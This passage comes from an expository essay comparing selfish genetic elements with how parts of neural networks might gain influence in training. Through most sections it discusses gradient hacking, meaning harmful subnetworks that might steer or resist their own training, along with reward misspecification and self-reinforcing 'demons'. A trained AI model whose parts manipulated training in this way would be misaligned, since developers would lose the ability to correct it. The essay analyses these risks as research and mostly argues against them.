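The rule also moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which Conjecture describes as leaving no slack. Some other methods accept any change that lowers the loss. A genetic algorithm, for example, copies whole networks, changes the copies at random and keeps the better ones. Suppose it produces a copy of the four-parameter network with *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.44. The helpful part has improved from 0.6 to 0.7, while the harmful part has worsened from −0.2 to −0.22. The loss falls from 0.18 to 0.135, so the copy replaces the original and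 the harmful part gains influence. Conjecture expects gradient hackers to appear much more readily under such methods.

Each step of ideal gradient descent also depends only on the current slopes, so help a part gave earlier or might give later cannot offset harm it does now.

Finally, gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. A subnetwork could be arranged so that any substantial change to it would cause large errors elsewhere. This kind of arrangement can work in organisms, as with the yeast gene *wtf4*, because spores that lack the gene die. But gradient descent does not test the effects of a step before taking it. It would change the subnetwork anyway, the loss would jump, and later steps would repair the damage.

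The argument's main assumptions are that the training examples come from a fixed source the network's outputs can't influence, that the slopes are exact, and that every part of the network connects to the loss through calculations that have slopes, so training can reach all of it. Real training departs from these assumptions, and Conjecture accepts that some departures might give a harmful part an opening. It also admits that its view rests partly on failed attempts to build gradient hackers by hand, which could have failed for lack of imagination rather than because of a real obstacle.

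Even under ideal conditions, part of the argument seems too strong. According to Conjecture, if a group of parameters causes bad behaviour, training will optimise away every element of the group. The four-parameter network trained on one example is a counterexample, because the error disappears while *cd* remains at −0.11. But *cd* gains nothing, since it has lost nearly half of its influence and the network as a whole no longer makes an error.

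### When selection and gradient descent agree

Natural selection also favours whatever improves the whole organism, yet it has produced transposons and meiotic drivers. If selection and gradient descent were the same process, we might expect training to produce selfish parts too. Several mathematical results equate them under certain conditions.

The simplest result takes a few lines. Start with a network and make a copy in which every parameter changes by a small random amount. Write *m* for the list of changes, and suppose each change is as likely as its opposite. Let the copy compete with the original, and let *g* be the list of slopes of fitness, which here means whatever makes a network more likely to win. For small changes, the copy's gain in fitness is approximately *g* · *m*, the sum of each slope times the change in its parameter. Suppose the copy wins with probability

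½ + *k*(*g* · *m*),

where *k* is the strength of selection. The parameters change by *m* if the copy wins and not at all if it loses, so the average change is the average of *m* × [½ + *k*(*g* · *m*)]. The first term averages to zero because opposite changes cancel. If each parameter's change has variance *σ*² and the changes are independent, the second term averages to

*kσ*² × *g*.

On average, selection therefore moves the parameters up the gradient of fitness. If fitness is the negative of the loss, this is the gradient descent update with step size *kσ*².

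Gradient descent and selection agree only on average, and there are two main objections to calling them equivalent. First, the programmer sets the step size directly in gradient descent, while under selection it depends on how large mutations are and how strongly selection acts. Second, the formula fails on steep slopes, because a probability cannot exceed 1, and it ignores curvature, which affects selection when mutations are larger. Real training takes finite steps, so the two processes can behave differently in practice.

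The other objection concerns noise. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length in the direction of the gradient, so almost all of any single mutation is unrelated to fitness. Training is noisy for a different reason, which is that it usually calculates the slopes on a small random batch of examples, hence the name *stochastic* gradient descent. Suppose two parameters have equal slopes on each example, but those slopes average zero over all the examples. Every batch then moves the two parameters up or down together, whereas under selection on random mutations they drift independently.

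Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, derived a more general connection from Price's equation. He wrote the change in a list of parameters as

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*.

The force *f* is the slope of performance. The metric *M* determines how far the parameters move in response to that slope. The bias *b* includes momentum, the tendency of some training methods to keep moving in the direction of earlier steps. The term *ξ* is random noise.

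In a population, *M* measures how much the parameters vary. Suppose half the networks have *a* = 0.5 and half have *a* = 0.7, and relative fitness rises by 2 for each unit of *a*. The two types then have fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2, so after selection they make up 40% and 60% of the population, and the average of *a* rises from 0.60 to 0.62. This rise of 0.02 is the variance of *a*, 0.01, times the slope of 2. If *a* did not vary, its average could not change, however steep the slope. In plain gradient descent, *M* is the step size, so a single network can improve without any variation. Frank describes the law as, at first, only a way of dividing a change into parts. He thinks its value lies in what it shows about different methods.

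Other work starts from models of evolving populations. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) treats the Lande equation, a standard formula for how selection changes a population's average traits, as a learning rule that climbs the gradient of fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) describes two results about networks. In 2021 Whitelam and colleagues showed that random mutation of a network's parameters approximates gradient descent with noise, and in 2023 Kucharavy and colleagues obtained stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case of a model from population genetics.

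Grimmer objects that Whitelam's version borrows its rule for accepting mutations from physics, and that Frank added the noise term to complete his equation without deriving it from the way chance acts in evolution. His own proof divides a large asexual population, subject to selection and mutation, into smaller groups and follows one of them through the generations. If the group's variation stays small, its average moves by gradient steps plus random noise. The variance of the noise must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any change in the variation within the tracked group. With noise of this size, ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution. Adam, a widely used training method with momentum, needs a small alteration to do the same.

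The proofs seem sound within their assumptions, but they don't cover selfish elements, because the competitors in them are whole genomes or whole lists of parameters. Grimmer notes that without sex, the entire genome behaves like one indivisible variant. Such a population has no meiosis to distort and no rival chromosome to attack. He also assumes that a genome's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is, whereas a gene that kills rival spores does better when it is common.

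In terms of Price's equation, these results concern the covariance between wholes. The biological cases depend on the covariance within wholes, and none of the results shows a counterpart to that in a single network. The results give no reason to expect defecting subnetworks in training, but they don't rule them out.

### A substitute for recombination

Training might also lack one of the protections that organisms have. Recombination keeps putting genes into new combinations, which breaks up sets of variants that spread at the organism's expense. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart. A network's parameters stay together throughout training, so nothing seems to prevent a group of them from coming to work together and continuing to do so. Two features of training might partly make up for the lack of recombination.

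One difference is that gradient descent calculates each parameter's contribution to the loss separately, whereas selection without sex keeps or rejects a genome as a unit. The copied network with *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.44 was selected because its better *ab* outweighed its worse *cd*. Recombination could correct this by combining the new *a* with the old *c*, which would lower the loss from 0.135 to 0.125. Gradient descent doesn't need recombination, and in the worked step it strengthened *ab* and weakened *cd* at the same time.

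Recombination also separates killer genes from the antidote genes that protect their carriers. Gradient descent removes much of the need for this because it assigns credit to each parameter separately. A killer gene gains only if there is a rival version of it to kill, and a subnetwork has no rival version.

But the separate credit each parameter receives depends on the other parameters. The slope for *c* is the error times *d*. Because *d* is negative, the step lowers *c*, and if *d* were positive, the same error would raise it. Gradient descent therefore adjusts a parameter according to its effect in combination with the current values of the others, while recombination exposes a gene to selection alongside many different genes.

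The other feature, dropout, comes closer to this. A network consists of layers of units, small calculations whose results feed into the next layer. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues trained networks in which each unit between the input and the output had a 50% chance of switching off on each example. They did this to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside several particular others. Such combinations often fit the training examples but fail on new ones. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network of this type was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and randomly leaving out a fifth of the image's pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

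Hinton and colleagues noted that dropout resembles a theory of why sex evolved that Livnat and colleagues published in 2008. Under this theory, selection over the long term favours genes that work well with a random set of partners. A gene that cannot count on particular partners has to be useful alone or with a few others. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented the theory as a motive for the method, because they wanted the same to be true of a network's units.

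They illustrated the idea with conspiracies. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person is 90% reliable, the plot of fifty succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Each plot of five succeeds 59% of the time, and at least one of the ten almost certainly succeeds.

The example suggests that dropout would also hinder a large harmful subnetwork. If a function needed ten particular units and each was on half the time, all ten would be on for only about one example in 1,000. Training would rarely strengthen that function, whether it was harmful or useful.

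Dropout can also hinder the removal of such a function. A training example that doesn't use a parameter contributes a slope of zero for it, so training could correct the harmful function on only one example in 1,000. After training, all the units are on, with their connections scaled down to compensate, and a function that was mostly idle during training could become active. Dropout therefore makes large cooperating groups less likely to form, but it is less useful against one that already exists.

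Dropout also lacks the lasting separation that makes recombination effective against drivers. When recombination separates a killer from its antidote, the two end up in different offspring and may never meet again. Dropout tests whether a unit can briefly do without its neighbours, but units switched off for one example return for a later one with the same parameters and the same neighbours.

The largest language models, which are networks trained to predict text, are generally trained without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that these models train on each piece of text only about once, so they have little opportunity to fit its incidental details. They trained three models with and without dropout, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. The models without it predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar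 and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than not using it. These models are small by current standards, but the results agree with what developers of larger ones already do.

Liu and colleagues also tested two methods of editing facts that their models had learned. One worked better on models trained without dropout, while the other worked about equally well with or without it. They think dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact. Srivastava and colleagues had considered such copying a poor way for a network to cope with dropout. If Liu and colleagues are right, dropout could make a harmful function harder to remove by spreading it over more places, but a difference in one of two editing methods is indirect evidence for that.

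### Harmful functions tied to useful ones

A harmful function can also survive because it uses the same parameters as a useful one. Crediting each parameter separately doesn't help then, because both functions depend on the same parameters. Conjecture notes that when a parameter affects the loss through several routes, gradient descent adds up the effects and updates the parameter based on the total.

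Suppose a network's output is simply the parameter *w*. For nine examples out of ten the correct output is 1, and for the tenth it is 0. Producing 1 is useful on the common examples and harmful on the rare ones. The average loss is

*L* = 0.9 × ½(*w* − 1)² + 0.1 × ½*w*²,

and its slope is 0.9(*w* − 1) + 0.1*w* = *w* − 0.9. Training therefore settles at *w* = 0.9. On the common examples the output is nearly right, and on the rare ones it is 0.9 where it should be 0. The harmful function keeps 90% of its full strength because weakening it would cost more on the other examples.

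A network can do better if it has a spare parameter *v* that affects only the rare examples, so that the output there is *w* + *v*. The loss can then reach zero, with *w* at 1 and *v* at −1. Large networks have many parameters, so training can often cancel a harmful side effect without giving up the useful function. This takes longer when the harm is rarer, because *v* changes only in response to the rare examples. With a step size of 0.1, the error on those examples halves about every 80 steps if they make up a tenth of the data, but takes about seven million steps to halve if they make up a millionth. The longest training runs by Liu and colleagues had 1.5 million steps. Methods such as Adam can speed this up because they take larger steps for parameters whose slopes are usually small.

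The harm in this example resembles the harmful mutations that build up inside a driver's inversion and spread because recombination rarely separates them from the driver. But a driver spreads by harming rivals, whereas training increases *w* only when that lowers the loss of the whole network. If the examples that *w* harms became more common, *w* would shrink, settling at 0.5 if they made up half of the total. The harm is a side effect that training leaves in place, so *w* does not defect in the sense used here, however bad the output on the rare examples is.

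Tolerance can become complete when the harm never appears in training. If the rare examples are missing from the data, the loss doesn't depend on them, so *v* has a slope of zero and *w* goes all the way to 1. Selection among animals is similarly weak against a cancer that appears only after they have finished breeding.

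## Where training can give a part a local advantage

A parameter's gradient depends on the values of other parameters, so a part that is already strong can grow faster than a weak one. This looks like the local advantage that transposons, drivers and tumours share.

Some networks and training methods also violate the assumptions behind Conjecture's argument that gradient descent leaves no room for harmful parts to persist. In some, only the parts chosen for an example learn from it. In others, the network's behavior determines which examples it trains on next.

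### How a strong pathway grows faster

A pathway is a chain of parameters through the layers of a network, each of which multiplies the signal it receives. If a pathway has *L* parameters, all equal to *a*, it multiplies its input by *u* = *a*^*L*, which is called its strength. The network adds the outputs of several parallel pathways. Let *e* be the correct output minus this total, and let the loss be ½*e*².

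If one parameter rises slightly, *u* rises by *a*^(*L*−1) times as much, because the other *L* − 1 parameters multiply the change. Gradient descent with small steps therefore changes each parameter at the rate *a*^(*L*−1)*e*, in units of time that depend on the step size. Each change then affects *u* through the same factor *a*^(*L*−1), and there are *L* parameters, so

d*u*/d*t* = *L* × *a*^(2*L*−2) × *e* = *L* *u*^(2−2/*L*) *e*.

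Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this law for networks of any depth. They also showed that the differences between the squares of a pathway's parameters stay constant during training. Parameters that all start small therefore remain nearly equal in size as they grow, which makes the assumption of equal parameters less restrictive than it looks.

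Dividing by *u* gives the proportional growth rate, *L* *u*^(1−2/*L*) *e*. At depth 2 this is 2*e* for every pathway, whatever its strength. At depth 3 it is 3*u*^(1/3)*e*, so the rate for a pathway of strength 0.2 is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times the rate for one of strength 0.1. At depth 4 the ratio is 1.41, and it approaches 2 as depth increases.

When two pathways start with small strengths, the stronger one has longer to build its lead. The table shows the stronger pathway's final share when the correct output is 1 and that pathway starts twice as strong as the other.

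| Starting strengths | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 67% | 73% | 77% |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 67% | 88% | 94% |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 67% | 97% | 99% |

At depth 3 and above, the stronger pathway can end up producing nearly all of the output. But every pathway stops growing once their combined output is correct, because the error *e* is then zero. The stronger pathway limits the weaker one's growth only by producing output that the weaker one would otherwise have produced. If the combined output overshoots, *e* becomes negative and every pathway shrinks, the strongest fastest. A cancerous clone, by contrast, keeps growing where healthy cells would stop.

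### What the winning pathway does for the network

The pathway that comes to dominate may also be the most useful one. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied networks that had to connect several sources of input to several kinds of output. A network could use a separate pathway for each pair of source and output, or one pathway shared by all pairs. The shared pathway learned from every pair, so it grew fastest and came to dominate.

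Once training covered about 40% of the pairs, the shared pathway reliably dominated, and the network also performed well on untrained pairs. The same threshold appeared with altered versions of standard image collections. Networks that started with large parameters instead of small ones learned the trained pairs just as well but failed on the others.

A pathway can also gain an advantage over another just by getting ahead early in training. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained networks with two pathways and temporarily blocked one from learning. When the block covered the first 150 passes through the data, the other pathway learned every feature, and the blocked one never caught up. A block of the same length late in training had almost no effect.

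They modelled this on experiments with kittens, in which covering one eye early in life caused a permanent loss of vision in that eye. When they also permanently removed one feature from the pathway that was free to learn, the blocked pathway later learned that feature and no others.

Which pathway produces the output can matter on new examples even when it makes no difference on the training examples. Kleinman and colleagues also trained networks to fill in missing entries in a table, after first training them on a different table. The earlier training could make the networks, especially deep ones, worse at the new task. This happened when features learned from the first table fit the known entries of the second well enough but predicted its missing entries badly. The old features had removed most of the error that would have driven the network to learn better ones.

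This makes the network perform worse, but only on examples that training does not include. An established part can keep its position this way without doing anything to its rivals.

Unequal growth can also improve performance on new examples. In a network with a single layer of units between input and output, all the units learn from the same error. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes how units that start out better aligned with the task receive larger updates, which improve their alignment further. The error they remove can no longer train the others, and weight decay, a steady pull on all parameters towards zero, then keeps those others small. A theory that ignored this process greatly underestimated how well the trained networks performed on new examples. When Göring and colleagues added it, the predictions matched the networks' performance.

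Such races may explain why the loss often stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models each drop in small networks as the moment the network learns a new feature. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that researchers have not established this stepwise pattern for the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks. The growth law comes from networks that only multiply and add, and may describe large language models poorly.

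### Large steps can undo the lead

The growth law also assumes very small steps. With larger ones, a single dominant pathway can become unstable.

Suppose the output has a small error *e*. One step of size *η* changes the output by about *η* × *S* × *e*, where *S* is the sum of *L* *u*^(2−2/*L*) over all the pathways. If *ηS* is 1, the step removes the error. If *ηS* is greater than 2, each step overshoots and leaves a larger error than before.

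For one pathway of depth 3 and strength 1, *S* is 3, so steps larger than 0.67 are unstable. If two pathways each have strength 0.5, *S* is 2 × 3 × 0.5^(4/3), or 2.38, and steps up to 0.84 are stable. With a step size between 0.67 and 0.84, training can settle on the shared solution but not on the single pathway.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that training with a large step size can shift strength from a leading pathway to its rival. At first the leading pathway takes over, as the growth law predicts. Then the error begins to swing between positive and negative, and strength passes from the leader to its rival until the network is stable again. Kim and Lee saw this in networks with two pathways of 20 layers each, and in a small nonlinear network. If the step is too large, a violent swing can push the leader's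 strength past zero.

Within this range, the step size limits how far any one pathway can dominate, whether or not its dominance does harm. Kim and Lee have not yet extended the analysis to networks made of separate modules.

### An early leader that faded

A part that gets ahead can later lose its lead. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each example contained two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third character for the network to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third.

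The network could rely only on the example, finding the matching character and copying its label. It could also learn during training which label belongs to each character, then look for that label in the example. Both strategies gave the right answer in training, so to tell them apart, the researchers tested the network on examples with the two labels swapped.

Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, which showed that it was relying on the example. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, it shifted towards the labels it had learned in training, and by the end it gave those instead. The two strategies shared parts. Units in the second layer kept nearly the same function throughout, while units in the first layer switched roles. Copying from the example emerged quickly only because the strategy of recalling learned labels was slowly developing at the same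 time.

When the researchers used the identical image for the third character and its match, the early strategy persisted. Which strategy lasted therefore depended on the data, and being first did not protect it. The two strategies also shared parts, so much of what one gained helped the other, which makes it hard to treat them as rivals in the way that two cell clones are.

### Experts that take the training data

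In a mixture-of-experts model, a small subnetwork called the router picks a few of many larger subnetworks, called experts, to process each piece of input. This lets developers build a model with many parameters that uses only some of them at a time.

An expert that the router doesn't pick has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The expert that is picked tends to improve, which makes the router more likely to pick it again. Suppose two experts start with errors of 0.98 and 1.00, an expert's error halves with every 1,000 examples it trains on, and the router always picks the expert with the lower error. After 3,000 examples the first expert's error is 0.12, while the second's is still 1.00 because it has never trained.

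This can make the whole network worse. Suppose half the examples are in English and half in French, and an expert that handles both can't get its error below 0.2, while an expert that specialises in one language can reach 0.05. Two specialists would do better, but the untrained expert's error is so much higher that the router never sends it the examples it needs to catch up.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google measured this problem in 2017. Without a penalty for uneven use, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 39.8. With the penalty, the busiest expert handled less than 1.5 times the average load and perplexity fell to about 35.6. The researchers described the imbalance as self-reinforcing, because favoured experts learn faster and the router then picks them more often.

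Of the cases in this section, this one is closest to defection. The favoured expert gains influence by receiving examples that other experts would have learned from, and the network does worse than it would if the examples were split evenly. But the router sends it those examples only because it does better on them at the time, and the expert isn't copied. It also can't accumulate changes that bring it more examples without making it better at the task, unless the router's scores stop tracking performance.

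Developers use several rules to keep the load balanced:

- **A penalty.** The Switch Transformer, which Google researchers described in 2021, multiplies each expert's share of the input by the average probability the router gives it, adds up the results and multiplies by the number of experts. With four equally used experts this gives 1. If one receives 70% and the others 10% each, and the probabilities match, it gives 2.08. Training adds a small fraction of this number to the loss.
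- **A capacity limit.** Each expert accepts only a fixed amount of input at a time. Any excess skips the expert layer and passes on unchanged.
- **A handicap.** DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router ranks them. After each training step, the number goes down for overloaded experts and up for underloaded ones.

If each expert's adjustment is 0.001 per step, an overloaded expert that leads an underloaded one by 0.02 loses its lead after ten steps. The handicap therefore works as suppression, since it removes the advantage of whichever expert is ahead. Like biological suppression, it has a drawback, because the router sometimes has to send input to a less suitable expert. DeepSeek's developers preferred the handicap partly because a large penalty in the loss can harm performance.

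### Behaviours that affect their own training data

In reinforcement learning, a network acts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Because the network learns only from the actions it tries, a behaviour can influence its own later training.

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce it, whether or not the developers intended that. The model helps predict which patterns might gain influence, but it doesn't measure how often training favours a harmful one.

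An inferior behaviour can persist if a program stops trying the better one. Suppose it can solve a problem in two ways. Method A always scores 0.5. Method B scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.7. The program tries each method once, then always uses the one with the higher average so far. If B fails on its first attempt, which happens 30% of the time, the program uses A forever, because it never tries B again and B's average stays at 0.

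Methods that follow the slope of the average reward have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a network uses behaviour B with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), where *θ* is a parameter and e is the base of natural logarithms. If B earns *d* more than the alternative on average, the slope of the average reward is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Training raises *θ* at this rate, and *p* changes by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so

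d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)² *d*.

At *p* = ½ this is *d*/16. At *p* = 1% it is about *d*/10,200, or roughly 640 times slower. In a population where variants multiply in proportion to their success, *p*(1 − *p*) would appear only once, and the slowdown would be about 25-fold. A common behaviour can therefore stay common long after a better one appears, because the network rarely produces the better one.

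This advantage is limited because the sign of the change in the formula depends only on *d*. A behaviour that earns less becomes rarer on average, however common it is, so being common only delays its replacement. Real training estimates the slope from a limited number of attempts, though, so it can't reinforce a rare behaviour that occurs in none of them.

The delay is longer when a behaviour determines which situations the network encounters. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a little more reward in the kitchen than in other rooms because it happened to learn the kitchen first. It then spends more time there and gets better at it, while its skills in the other rooms stay poor. The advantage of staying in the kitchen grows, although a robot that had practised everywhere would earn more.

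Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, lists influence over which situations are sampled as one way a part with its own goal might steer training. The robot example shows that a habit can have this effect without any such goal. Developers reduce the problem by making the network try varied actions, for instance by adding a reward bonus for less predictable behaviour, although some of the actions it tries will be worse.

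Whether the habit harms the whole depends on how we measure success. The robot that stays in the kitchen earns less reward than it could. But when the reward measures the wrong thing, a behaviour can earn a high reward and still serve the system's users badly. The conflict is then between two measures of the whole network's success, and all the network's parts may gain together.

### Self-reinforcing patterns in imperfect search

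The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more general way that harmful patterns might arise. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, 2020) begins with a ball rolling down a hilly surface, a common picture of gradient descent. The ball's position represents the parameters, and its height represents the loss. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can keep it from reaching a much deeper valley nearby.

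If the ball passes many bumps that push it in different directions, it follows whichever one has the most effect on its path. As this repeats, Wentworth argues, the ball tends to end up among bumps that are good at steering it, and eventually between high walls that keep it from leaving. He calls such patterns "demons", although they need not be intelligent.

He offers three real examples. The first is from the early history of life. Chemical systems tend towards lower free energy, the energy available to do work, but they can get stuck behind barriers. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more of the same chemicals. The second is selfish genes, including drivers that produce an excess of males. The third is a company that seeks profit but in practice rewards whatever makes its managers look good, including changes to how it evaluates them.

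A driver spreads because it leaves more copies than its rivals. A bump on the ball's path leaves no copies, so the comparison holds only if the ball meets a series of bumps and the stronger ones repeatedly win. When a commenter asked how this differs from a ball simply rolling into a pit, Wentworth replied that the difference depends on whether bumps compete. He thought they would compete only where a bump that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it later. He would not expect demons on a surface of random noise, where one place has no relation to the next. He did not know how to measure whether a surface has this property, and he left open how often it occurs.

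Another reader pointed out that developers can restart a training run, go back to an earlier saved version or run several attempts at once. One stuck run need not trap them, whereas a population of animals cannot return to an earlier state.

### A toy landscape with ridges

A programmer who had read Wentworth's post tested the idea in February 2020 on a simple mathematical function. The search adjusts one main coordinate, *x*₀, and 16 side coordinates, *x*₁ to *x*₁₆, all starting at zero. The loss is

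*L*(*x*) = −*x*₀ + *ε* Σ *x*ⱼ *s*ⱼ(*x*),

where the sum covers the 16 side coordinates and *ε* is 0.0025. Each *s*ⱼ is a pattern of hills made from five random waves, and it repeats every 2π in every direction. The term −*x*₀ rewards steady movement along the main coordinate. Each hill pattern counts in proportion to its own side coordinate, so pattern 7 becomes stronger as *x*₇ moves away from zero. If the ridges of pattern 7 also tend to push the search further in that direction, the pattern strengthens itself.

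The run lasted 5,000 steps. For about the first 2,500, *x*₀ rose steadily and the side coordinates wandered roughly at random. Then some of the side coordinates grew rapidly as a combination of patterns reinforced itself. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local valley and made almost no further progress.

Random movement cannot explain the second phase. Each step adds noise of about 0.05 to each side coordinate, which would move it roughly 2.4 from the start over 2,500 steps. A typical wave pattern has slopes of about 3, so a single pattern can cancel the pull of −*x*₀ only when its side coordinate reaches roughly 130. The hills are the only other source of sideways movement, so they must push the coordinates the rest of the way.

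But the programmer acknowledged that the feedback is built into the function and agreed that the model was contrived. Each pattern has a coordinate whose only special role is to make that pattern stronger, and there is no evidence that the parameters of a real network have this relationship to the shape of its loss. The programmer also said little about how common such traps are.

It is also unclear whether the patterns compete. Another reader reproduced the trap with only one side coordinate and a much larger *ε* of 0.10. That version has a single hill pattern, so nothing competes with it. The programmer found a set of random waves for which no trap formed, and took this as a sign that selection among patterns still mattered. The reader replied that the ridges there happened to run at right angles to the main direction, and that the search might get caught on the first ridge at any other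 angle. This explanation is simpler and fits the one-coordinate runs. Showing selection would require finding that the winning pattern is usually the one that pushes hardest, rather than the first one the search reaches.

The programmer called the search ordinary gradient descent, but the code makes every step the same length, 0.2, before adding noise. If the slope is 1 along the main coordinate and 9 across it, the search moves only 0.022 forward, a ninth of what it would move without the sideways slope. Ordinary gradient descent moves each coordinate in proportion to its own slope, so steep walls to the side would not slow the forward movement in this way. One reader suggested that the fixed step length explained much of the slowdown. Another answered that the hills also vary along the main coordinate, so they can slope against the search and block it directly. Both effects probably contribute.

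A trap is less likely to be complete when there are many directions to escape in, so the readers also tried a larger version. With 1,000 side coordinates and 10,000 steps, the search still seemed to be heading for a trap. This addresses the objection about the number of directions, but the function has the same built-in feedback at any size.

Even if such traps occur in real training, they do a different kind of harm than a selfish gene does. The *t* haplotype makes a mouse population worse off than it was before. In the toy model, the search keeps moving downhill but stops far above the low loss it could have reached.

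### The peacock's tail

Kidd compares Wentworth's idea with runaway sexual selection, often called Fisherian runaway. Peahens might come to prefer males with long tails by chance, or because a male that survives with a long tail is likely to be healthy. Long-tailed males then have more offspring. Their sons inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so the tail and the preference spread together.

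If a long tail makes a male 20% less likely to survive but gets him 50% more matings if he does, he leaves on average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many offspring as a short-tailed male. Tails can keep getting longer over generations until the extra deaths cancel the extra matings.

Kidd likens the peacock's tail to gradient hacking that hides an improvement. A shorter tail would help a peacock escape predators, but mate choice hides this benefit because a short-tailed male finds fewer mates. Long-tailed birds would also do worse than their plainer ancestors in a place with more predators. A network that has learned a convenient substitute for its real task can similarly fail when conditions change.

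Even so, Kidd answers no to the question in his title. No agent chose the long tail, and gradient descent has no population of birds whose preferences reinforce one another. He also thinks natural and sexual selection are probably noisier than gradient descent and more likely to get stuck. He suggests that local search alone might produce something similar without a goal-directed part, but offers no experiment to show it.

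The peacock is also a doubtful case of a part gaining by harming the whole. A long-tailed male is less likely to survive but leaves more offspring, so his genes for a long tail and his other genes both benefit. The harm is mainly to the population, in which more males die.

Training has a version of the mutual reinforcement between peacocks' tails and peahens' preference for them. In a pathway of depth 2, each parameter speeds up the other's growth until the error reaches zero. The tails stop growing only when the deaths they cause outweigh the matings they bring.

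Training could also favour parts with separate goals because they make the whole perform better, which would be less troubling. In *Selection processes for subagents*, Kidd offers five rough ideas about how such parts might arise. For example, an animal that meets a predator may not know at first whether to fight or run. It could save time by preparing both responses in parallel and choosing one when it learns how strong the predator is. If each response needs its own planning, the brain might contain two planners with different aims. Kidd also suggests that parts might work against each other because the conflict exposes mistakes, much as a company hires people to attack its own computer systems.

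## Where parts of trained systems are copied

A single training run adjusts a subnetwork in place without copying it. But developers also copy whole models, small add-on sets of parameters and individual units, and they train new models on text that older ones wrote. In each case, a part could become more common without helping the network it belongs to. Whether this happens depends on what determines how often the part is copied, and on whether the part can influence that.

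### Copying whole networks

Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe genetic algorithms that test a population of networks on a task, then fill the next generation with copies of the best performers and add random noise to the copied weights. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, the networks also learn by gradient descent. Periodically, the program replaces the weights of the weakest networks with those of the strongest, and training continues with slightly altered settings.

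Suppose 20 networks train in this way, and in each round the program replaces the weights of the four worst with those of the four best. One network contains a harmful subnetwork but does well because its other parts are good. If it and its copies keep taking the top places, their number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and then all 20 in six rounds. The program copies all the weights together, so the harmful subnetwork still has no advantage over the rest of its network, and the covariance within wholes in Price's equation is zero.

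Some genetic algorithms build each new network from two parents, taking each part from one or the other at random. Each part therefore competes with its counterpart in the other parent, as a gene variant competes with the one on the matching chromosome. But genes encode the proteins that carry out meiosis, so a variant can affect which of the two is inherited. The code that mixes two networks runs outside both of them, and no weight in either can affect its random choices.

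### Merging

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging the weights of several versions of one model, each trained further with different settings, often produces a more accurate model than the best single version.

Averaging the weights of several versions of a model weakens any part that only one version contains. Suppose a subnetwork multiplies its input by two weights, which are both 1 in one version and 0 in four others. Each weight averages 0.2, so the subnetwork's strength falls from 1 to 0.04. With three weights it would fall to 0.008. Averaging therefore breaks up functions that depend on several weights, somewhat as recombination breaks up a driver. It does not change a harmful part that all the versions inherited from their common starting model.

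Under other merging rules, a large change to a weight in one version can override smaller changes in the others, whether or not the large change is useful. In TIES-merging, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, the program adds up the changes that the versions made to each weight, keeps only those that go in the same direction as the total, and averages them. If two versions raised a weight by 0.1 and a third lowered it by 0.3, the total is −0.1, so the merged model lowers the weight by 0.3.

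This local advantage can last because people also merge models that are themselves merges, and the lowered weight enters the next merge at full size. Developers usually test merged models and discard the bad ones, so the tests would have to miss a harmful change for it to spread. The arithmetic shows only that such changes could spread under this rule.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of weights that modifies a large model. Microsoft researchers introduced the most common kind, LoRA, in 2021. It leaves the large model's weights fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables to a large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, a typical adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

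People publish adapters online, and others load them into their own copies of the same base model, so how many copies of an adapter exist doesn't depend on the success of any one model that uses it. An adapter can also be copied without the rest of the network, unlike most parts of a network. It is probably the closest counterpart in current AI systems to a transposon that moves between species, although it can move only between models with the same structure.

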